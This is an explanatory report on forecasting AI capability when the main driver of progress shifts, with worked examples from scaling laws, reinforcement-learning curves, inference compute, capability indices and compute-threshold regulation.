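# Forecasting AI progress when its main driver changes

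## What drives AI progress, and how the main driver has changed since 2020

Most forecasters estimate how capable AI systems will be by fitting a line to past measurements and extending it. This can work for years while AI companies keep increasing the same inputs at a steady rate, but it can fail when they start increasing a different input.

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Between 2020 and 2023 they improved mainly because developers trained larger models on more text. From late 2024 the gains came mainly from a second kind of training, in which models practise solving problems, and from letting models work longer on each answer. In 2026 training on text began to improve quickly again.

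A driver is an input or method whose growth accounts for a large share of the capability gains in a period. A driver switch occurs when a different driver begins to account for most of the gains. Drivers are things a company can spend money on, such as computing power or practice problems, while a measure of capability, such as a test score, shows what the spending achieved. A forecaster who has only the measure can see that models are improving but cannot tell what would make them stop improving.

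### One model's path from raw text to an answer

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a convenient example because the company published its method. Like other language models, it began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. The model makes a guess, and the training program compares it with the real text and adjusts the model slightly. Leading models repeat this process over about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little skill at working through a hard problem.

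Developers judge a base model by its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. This is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token of text it has not seen before, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "like" a probability of 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.25 after "I really like", the negative natural logs are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss over those two tokens is their average, 1.04. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reported that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's own test text. The probability given to a typical correct token therefore rose from about 37% to about 40%. Losses from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the test text and on how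 each model divides text into tokens.

DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a score. The tasks had answers that a computer could check. For example, the model might work out 17 × 24 over several lines and finish with 408. The program checks only the final answer, and a correct one makes that kind of working more likely next time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, emphasizes in a primer how simple this was: R1 got no credit for good intermediate steps, yet it learned to write long chains of reasoning that improved its answers. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage cost DeepSeek around $1 million, compared with the tens of millions that leading companies often spent on pretraining one model.

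Models learn much less per token from reinforcement learning (RL) than from pretraining. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord calculated that a model can learn at most about 3 bits of information from each token in pretraining. In RL on long problems, it writes 10,000 tokens or more and then learns at most one bit, which is whether its answer was right or wrong. Ord warns against relying too heavily on these limits. He guesses that RL makes models very good at the subjects they practise and does less for everything else. If that is right, a rising test score under RL is weaker evidence about untested abilities than the same rise was under pretraining.

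Inference compute is the computation a model uses to produce each answer once it is in use. R1's first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and the May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. The Epoch AI primer notes that the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to think for longer, and that RL made the extra tokens useful. This makes it hard to name a single driver for the period. In a separate analysis of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI found that heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

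### Two measures of capability

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein. The model would therefore finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person close to five hours, though its own working time could be shorter or longer. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

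The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) exists because a single test stops measuring progress once models approach its maximum score. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The practical maximum is about 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A line through those scores would show progress halting in 2025, even though models were still improving.

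The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. It uses a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, as the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and scores 60%. The method places B above A. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) at 147, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) at 158.6.

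Pretraining loss also measures progress, but it covers only one driver. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on RL at all. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and keeps its own version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. These figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress in those years.

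### The sequence since 2020

Pretraining scale was the main driver from 2020 to 2023. According to Ord, OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023 while keeping its approach more or less the same. Each new GPT took roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate performance to inputs such as compute and data, let companies estimate how much more pretraining would improve performance before paying for it.

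OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within weeks, the press reported that the largest companies were disappointed by their latest pretraining runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, and the field was now back in an "age of wonder and discovery". *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, quotes the interview and argues that observers were wrong to take it as the end of progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same moment more calmly in early 2025, saying that from time to time "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit". Amodei's description has proved more accurate. Sutskever was right that the gains from pretraining had stalled,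 but companies went on to scale reinforcement learning (RL).

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and had a lukewarm reception. GPT-5 followed in August with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the reduction. Another hundredfold increase would have occupied perhaps half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and RL offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. The same article reports that spending on RL and other later training could not keep growing at its rate at the time for much more than a year. On this account, pretraining could still improve models but was temporarily a worse investment than RL.

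Pretraining became a good use of compute again in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's record as showing that its gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen about seven times faster than before. RL also remained in use. Microsoft AI (2026) describes steady gains from running it for many thousands of steps on its MAI-Thinking-1 model, after doing its own pretraining.

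These dates fit OpenAI best. In late 2026, nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's ECI scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same switch to RL, made a year later. A chart of the best model from any company combines these switches, so it may show a gradual bend where each company's own scores bent sharply.

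### Why one series supports several forecasts

An invented capability index has ten half-yearly readings: 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 110, 112, 116, 120, 124. It rises 2 points per half-year until the seventh reading, then 4 points per half-year. Three explanations for the change fit the readings equally well.

If the trend continues at its recent pace, the index keeps gaining 4 points a step. If the change was a one-off jump, in which a new driver added 6 extra points over three steps, the index now returns to its old pace of 2 points a step. If the old driver is exhausted and nothing has replaced it, the gains shrink, for example by half at each step.

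| Reading | Trend continues | One-off jump | Old driver exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 128 | 126 | 126 |
| 12th | 132 | 128 | 127 |
| 15th | 144 | 134 | 127.9 |
| 20th | 164 | 144 | 128.0 |

Fitting a straight line through all ten readings does not settle which story is right. The line reaches about 147 at the twentieth reading, close to the one-off jump, because the seven older readings outweigh the three new ones. Waiting a year doesn't help much either, because the second and third stories differ by only one point at the twelfth reading. Real scores are uncertain by more than that. Epoch AI, for example, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1, with a range from 153.0 to 157.2. It would take years to settle the question from scores alone, so in the meantime a forecaster has to look at the drivers.

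Forecasters have faced this problem in practice. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. With newer models, the estimated doubling time fell to about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the first rate and about 100 hours at the second.

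### Rules that rely on training compute

Lawmakers have also made such forecasts, mostly implicitly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as individual additions or multiplications). A US executive order used 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26. Caputo objected in 2025 that all such thresholds assume that pretraining scale is what makes models capable. A company can make a model more capable without crossing the threshold by letting it think longer when it is used.

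The return of pretraining has not repaired these rules, because much of the improvement has come from better methods. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their day, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, according to a post on X by company co-founder Sam McCandlish, reported by 机器之心. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier below that figure even with no limit on the pace of its research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would burden small developers and estimated that leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOPs to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). For Claude, at least, McCandlish's figure is better evidence, and it is lower by a factor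 of ten or more.

A limit on pretraining loss would have a similar gap. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan replied that a loss limit alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

### The questions a forecaster has to answer

The order matters, since the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

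1. How much capability does each driver add for a given increase in its input?
2. Which driver produced the gains of 2024 and 2025, when several changed at once?
3. What lies behind the faster pretraining gains of 2026, and how far have they carried over into capability?
4. Has the overall trend changed, or could noise and the choice of measure explain the bend?
5. If it has changed, is the faster pace a temporary catch-up or a lasting one?
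6. How often did the main driver change in earlier machine learning and in computer chips, and what happened to the overall trend each time?
7. Should the forecast extend the overall trend, or add up what each driver can still deliver?
8. How can a model of progress represent one driver flattening out while another takes over?
9. What could become the next main driver, and how soon?
10. What probabilities should go on each path, and what new evidence should move them?

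## How much capability each driver buys

The effect of tenfold more compute depends on where a company uses it. In pretraining, it removes about a third of the model's remaining reducible loss. In reinforcement learning (RL), it can produce half of a training run's total gain or almost none of it, depending on how far the run has progressed. Used for longer answers, it often adds about 30 percentage points on a hard reasoning test. A forecaster therefore cannot apply the slope measured for one driver to another.

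### Pretraining: a slow fall towards a floor

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the final loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

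L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a company with a fixed budget can train a bigger model only by using less text.

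Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Jared Kaplan and others had used their 2020 scaling law to recommend a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text for each tenfold increase in compute. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and beat it on a large range of tests. The 2020 law had also fitted its own data, but those experiments used the same training schedule for every run, which understated how much a model could learn on a shorter schedule.

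The constants in the formula also turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted them again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded an exponent enough to bias the predictions. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected one implies about 20. Starting from Chinchilla and splitting each increase equally between model and text, the corrected formula gives these losses:

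| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 10 times more | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 times more | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 times more | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase produces about two-thirds of the gain from the one before. The first raises the probability of a typical correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%. Under the original constants, the first increase would reduce loss by 0.072, which is more than a third too high if the corrected fit is right.

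Researchers now treat the formula mainly as a historical starting point. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it fits Hoffmann's own data well, but that its predictions for larger models get worse as the gap in compute widens. *Skaling* (2026) adds a single exponent that lets model size and data affect each other, which cuts extrapolation errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the formula has no theoretical basis, a small neural network fits the losses better, and analysts who leave out the floor badly underestimate the exponents.

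Long extrapolations can still work. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But OpenAI was predicting the results of its own training method on its own test text, and an outsider who borrows published constants has neither advantage. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also cites a survey that found scaling laws fitted to small models unreliable.

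The table is most likely to fail because of data. The formula assumes that the model sees each token only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, and repeated text helps less each time. The third row needs about as much text as leading models already use, and the fourth needs three times that. Companies also deliberately depart from 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers train a small model on far more text because it is cheaper to run.

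### Reinforcement learning: an S-curve with a movable ceiling

RL scores have a maximum, since a model cannot solve more than all of the problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after the run has used compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises.

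The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a computer could check. Every 100 training steps, it tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of the training set, with 16 attempts at each. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), and the longest run took 100,000. The S-curve fitted to the first half of that run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the type of curve used for pretraining, was fitted to the same data and predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. A forecaster who uses the wrong type of curve can therefore miss a ceiling even with good data.

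The fitted steepness for that run was 1.70. With that value, a run makes 2% of its total gain by a tenth of the midpoint compute, 50% by the midpoint and 98% by ten times the midpoint. Nearly all of the improvement therefore falls within a hundredfold range of compute. The estimate at the low end is rough because Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit.

The ceiling depends on the model, the training method and the set of problems. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens, instead of the standard 14,000, slowed its improvement at first but raised the ceiling. Most other changes to the method affected only how quickly a run reached its ceiling. A flattening curve is therefore good evidence that a run is near its ceiling, but weak evidence about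 where the next run will level off.

Work from 2026 supports the S-curve but shows how hard it is to recognise early. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once on mathematics and once on mathematics with some coding. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps, and the two fits were almost indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the S-curve predicted. Meta has reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model, but these cannot rule out a ceiling because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

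Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems similar to the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also tested other subjects and found that their predictions held up well in mathematics but less reliably in coding and planning.

Whether researchers find a scaling law can depend on how they measure performance. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small agents in two video games. The agents' average game scores did not extrapolate. The team then compared agents on the same game levels and gave them Elo ratings, as used to rank chess players. These ratings rose steadily, by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend held for runs up to 100 times larger. On the usual Elo scale, a 241-point advantage means winning about four times in five. Zheng and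 colleagues still doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law, because in one game the best model size at first shrank as compute grew.

### Inference: equal gains for equal multiples

When a model uses more tokens on a test, its accuracy often rises by about the same number of points each time the number of tokens increases tenfold. The simplest explanation is that more tokens allow more attempts. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model with a 3% chance of solving a problem in one attempt therefore has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

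The problems on a test vary in difficulty. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 30% for a fifth of the problems, 3% for another fifth, and 0.3%, 0.03% and 0.003% for the remaining three fifths. With one attempt per problem, the model solves 7% of the test. With 10 attempts it solves 25%, with 100 it solves 45%, with 1,000 it solves 65%, and with 10,000 it solves 84%. Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly one more group of problems, so the share solved forms a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts.

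Similar reasoning plausibly applies to a long chain of thought, because it lets a model try an approach, check it and start again, even though it isn't a series of independent attempts. The line in the example would bend if most problems were of similar difficulty, since accuracy would jump and then stall. It would also bend if the model had no chance at some problems, since accuracy would level off below 100%. Repeated attempts also help only if a person or program can pick out the correct one.

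In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reads a chart OpenAI published with o1 as showing that 100 times more inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. Ord finds a similar improvement for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, though for some other pairings of model and test, scores level off earlier or rise more slowly.

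### Ord's case that RL scales badly

Ord makes two separate arguments, one from theory and one from OpenAI's charts.

The theoretical argument rests on the contrast between about 3 bits per token in pretraining and at most one bit per attempt in RL. In the essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord derives the 3-bit figure by starting with the roughly 16 bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Taking into account how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and using the preceding text reduces it further to about 3. As a check, Ord estimates that GPT-4 can store roughly 3 bits per training token.

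The pass/fail result of an RL attempt provides a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, it provides about 0.47 bits because success is mostly expected. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, each token yields at most 0.0001 bits, which is 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour or more, which increases the gap to around 3 million times.

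These are upper limits, and Ord lists reasons they might matter less than they seem to. Developers can give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or a fail. One bit about whether a solution worked may also be worth more than many bits about the exact wording of a website comment.

OpenAI's o1 announcement included a second chart, which showed the AIME score rising with RL compute. Ord judges that the horizontal axes of both charts cover a factor of about 100. Over that range of RL compute, the score rose from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half as steeply as in the inference chart. RL therefore needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain, or 10,000 times more compute where inference needs 100 times more.

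Ord's figure of 10,000 is rounded up. He reads a rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL compute, which implies that a 60-point rise takes about 4,000 times as much. A later OpenAI chart for o3, on which the score rises from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000, implies about 7,000. Even at these lower figures, RL needs a far larger increase in compute than inference does for the same gain.

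Ord then compares RL with pretraining, where the rounding matters more. Two earlier estimates, one by Epoch AI, suggest that matching the gain from the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute behind each new GPT takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three orders of magnitude. Ord doubles this to six for RL, so a GPT-sized step from RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. If RL needs 1.8 times as many orders of magnitude as inference, as the o1 readings imply, the increase is about 300,000-fold. A company whose RL already costs as much as its pretraining could not afford either increase, but the estimate is too sensitive to rounding to predict when progress would slow.

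The theoretical argument does not explain the slope on the charts. If RL were always 30,000 times less efficient, its curve would start further to the right on a logarithmic axis but climb just as steeply. For the slope to be shallower, efficiency must keep falling during training, which could happen if answers get longer. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps, which alone would halve the slope. Developers could limit this loss by controlling answer length.

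Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects to Ord's reading of the charts because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and each chart has only a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In a study by Khatri and colleagues, performance climbed more than twice as steeply with the best method as with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. A doubling would be enough to close the gap between RL and inference that Ord found. The study's runs were much smaller than o1 or o3, so although it shows that the slope can change, it doesn't show that OpenAI's has. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to save RL compute while RL was such a small part of the budget.

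Another objection is that the charts compare the two drivers only on problems both can solve. Epoch AI notes that RL lets models complete tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference, including many of METR's. There is no exchange rate between RL and inference for those tasks. Ord's figures are best used as a rough guide to mathematics scores in 2024 and 2025, not as a limit on what RL can achieve.

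### Training costs once, inference costs every time

A company pays for pretraining and RL once per model, however many people use it, but pays for inference with every answer. The cheaper way to improve a model therefore depends on how much people use it.

Suppose pretraining costs $100 million, RL adds $1 million and each answer costs one cent. Ord estimates that ten times as much RL improves a model about as much as three times as many tokens per answer. The extra RL costs $9 million once, while the extra tokens add two cents to every answer, so RL is the better buy for a company that expects to sell more than 450 million answers. Once RL costs $100 million, as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase costs $900 million, and the company would have to sell more than 45 billion answers to justify it. RL was therefore a bargain at first, when companies spent little on it.

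Epoch AI estimates that the inference cost of a fixed level of capability also falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match it in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so Epoch AI puts the saving at about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Much of the overall decline comes from small models trained to imitate larger ones, and the small models can do better on benchmarks than in practice.

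A forecast about inference-heavy systems should therefore give one date for when AI can first do a job and another for when it is cheap enough for widespread use. If costs fell at the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

### Why the drivers multiply one another

RL reinforces a model's correct answers, so it needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. A stronger base model succeeds more often and on harder problems, so the same RL compute produces a larger gain. When Khatri and colleagues repeated their training on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

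Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the effects of pretraining and RL in chess, where they had enough compute to vary both. They pretrained small language models on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would play after a given amount of RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly fixed amount to the score, and that amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. A forecast therefore has to make the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute depend on the amount of pretraining.

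For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the budget for RL also rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A test with a language model trained on mathematical text showed the same advantage from longer pretraining. The largest model in either test had a billion parameters, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

RL also increases how much inference a model can use. Ord estimates that it let the first reasoning models make use of chains of thought about 30 times longer than those of the models they were built from. It is harder to establish how much of the progress since then came from those longer chains.

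However, RL and repeated attempts partly substitute for each other. In most of the mathematics tests run by Cheng and colleagues, RL raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. RL had mostly taught the model to quickly reach answers it could already have found by luck. A company that already generates many answers and can check them would gain less from RL. The exception was BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, where RL raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

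A forecaster who estimates each driver's gain separately and adds up the gains will get a total that is too low if a better base model makes reinforcement learning (RL) more productive, and too high if RL and repeated attempts solve the same problems.

| Driver | Functional form | Ceiling | Cost pattern | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Loss above the floor falls by about a third per tenfold increase in compute | The unpredictability of text, a loss of about 1.82 in the corrected fit | Once per model | New text, then compute |
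| Reinforcement learning | S-curve against the logarithm of compute, nearly straight in the middle | Set by the base model, method and tasks; 0.645 in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues | Once per model, and small until RL rivals pretraining | Long attempts that each yield little information |
| Inference | Accuracy rises roughly in line with the logarithm of tokens | Problems the model has almost no chance of solving | With every answer | What users will pay per answer |

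## Working out which driver produced the gains of 2024 and 2025

At OpenAI, most of the capability gains of 2024 and 2025 came after pretraining, from RL and from the longer answers that RL made useful. Dividing the credit between those two is harder, because a model needs RL before it can make use of the extra tokens. Outsiders can compare models with the same pretraining, compare models that write the same number of tokens, track what each release costs per task, or run a regression on the inputs they know. Each of these methods fails to separate some of the drivers.

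### Comparing models with the same pretraining

If two models share a base model, pretraining cannot explain a difference between them. Companies rarely say which base model a product uses, but an equal pretraining loss suggests that the pretraining was at least equally good. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

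| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Lower pretraining loss explains almost none of the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The comparison cannot show how much of the 22 points came from RL. Both o1 and o3 write long chains of thought before answering and GPT-4o does not, so the difference includes RL, extra inference and every other change OpenAI made after pretraining. Lorica credits RL with much of the gain, but that share has to include the effect of the longer chains of thought. Equal loss is also weaker evidence than a shared base model would be. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, as Mowshowitz notes, and two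 models that match on that sample could still differ on other data.

Non-reasoning models offer a rough control group. Epoch AI found that they gained about 6 ECI points a year. The top ECI score among reasoning models rose from 142.7 in December 2024 (o1) to 150.0 in August 2025 (GPT-5), a rate of about 11 points a year. But companies had moved much of their effort to reasoning models by then, so the gains of non-reasoning models probably understate what pretraining could have delivered.

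### Why GPT-4.5 misled people about pretraining

Many observers took GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception as evidence that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 but scored 5.5 points below o1, which was already on sale and had a worse pretraining loss.

o1 had gone through RL for reasoning and GPT-4.5 had not, so this comparison shows only that o1's RL and longer answers added more than GPT-4.5's extra pretraining, which may still have helped. GPT-4o is a fairer match for GPT-4.5 because neither reasons at length, and GPT-4.5 beat it by 10 points. That gap is only an approximate measure of what the extra pretraining added, since OpenAI may also have improved its other training methods between the two models.

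Expectations were also too high. Earlier GPTs had each followed a hundredfold increase, so a tenfold one was only half a step on a logarithmic scale.

A fair test would have applied o3's RL to GPT-4.5's base model. If the gains were additive, that model would have scored about 159 (GPT-4.5's 137 plus the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3). It might have scored higher, since Shen and colleagues found in chess experiments that RL adds more to a better-pretrained model.

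Forecasters can learn about cost from GPT-4.5. Ten times the pretraining added 10 points, which was poor value when RL offered 22 points for far less money. That could change if RL became expensive or pretraining became cheaper.

### Holding the number of tokens fixed

An analyst can separate the effect of RL from that of inference by measuring how much a reasoning model improves on its predecessor when it writes no more than the predecessor did. Ord reports in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most of the initial gain from reasoning models required longer chains of thought. The evidence comes from Epoch AI's test results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at different lengths, and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6.

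Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. The line's value at Sonnet 3.6's token count estimates what Sonnet 3.7 would score with answers of that length. The difference between that estimate and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain at a fixed token budget. The rest of the improvement came with longer answers.

| Test | Gain with equal tokens | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
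|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition papers) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the full gain took about 30 times as many tokens per answer. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited RL with about half the improvement, by testing Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode switched off. But even with reasoning off, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so they credited RL with some of the benefit of longer answers, an error that Ord's line corrects for.

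Ord had to assume that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 on the same base model as Sonnet 3.6. The nearly identical losses that Kaplan later published support that assumption. However, Sonnet 3.6 had already been through its own post-training, so the 6 points on MATH cover only what Anthropic added afterwards. The 92% on the mock AIME is probably too high, because scores cannot keep rising in a straight line as they approach 100%. Ord found that with an S-curve, longer answers still accounted for the larger share of the gain.

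The shares credited to RL and to longer answers also depend on which is counted first, which is a harder problem. On MATH level 5, adding RL first gives 6 points, and longer answers then add 28. If Sonnet 3.6 would gain nothing from writing 30 times as much, because it had not learned to use the extra length, then adding longer answers first would give nothing and RL would add all 34 points. RL's share would then be 18% or 100%, depending on the order, and the average of the two, known as the Shapley value, would be 59%.

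Ord's percentages can therefore be used to estimate how much of the gain users pay for with every answer, but not how much would have been lost without RL. Longer answers also can't fully replace training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget.

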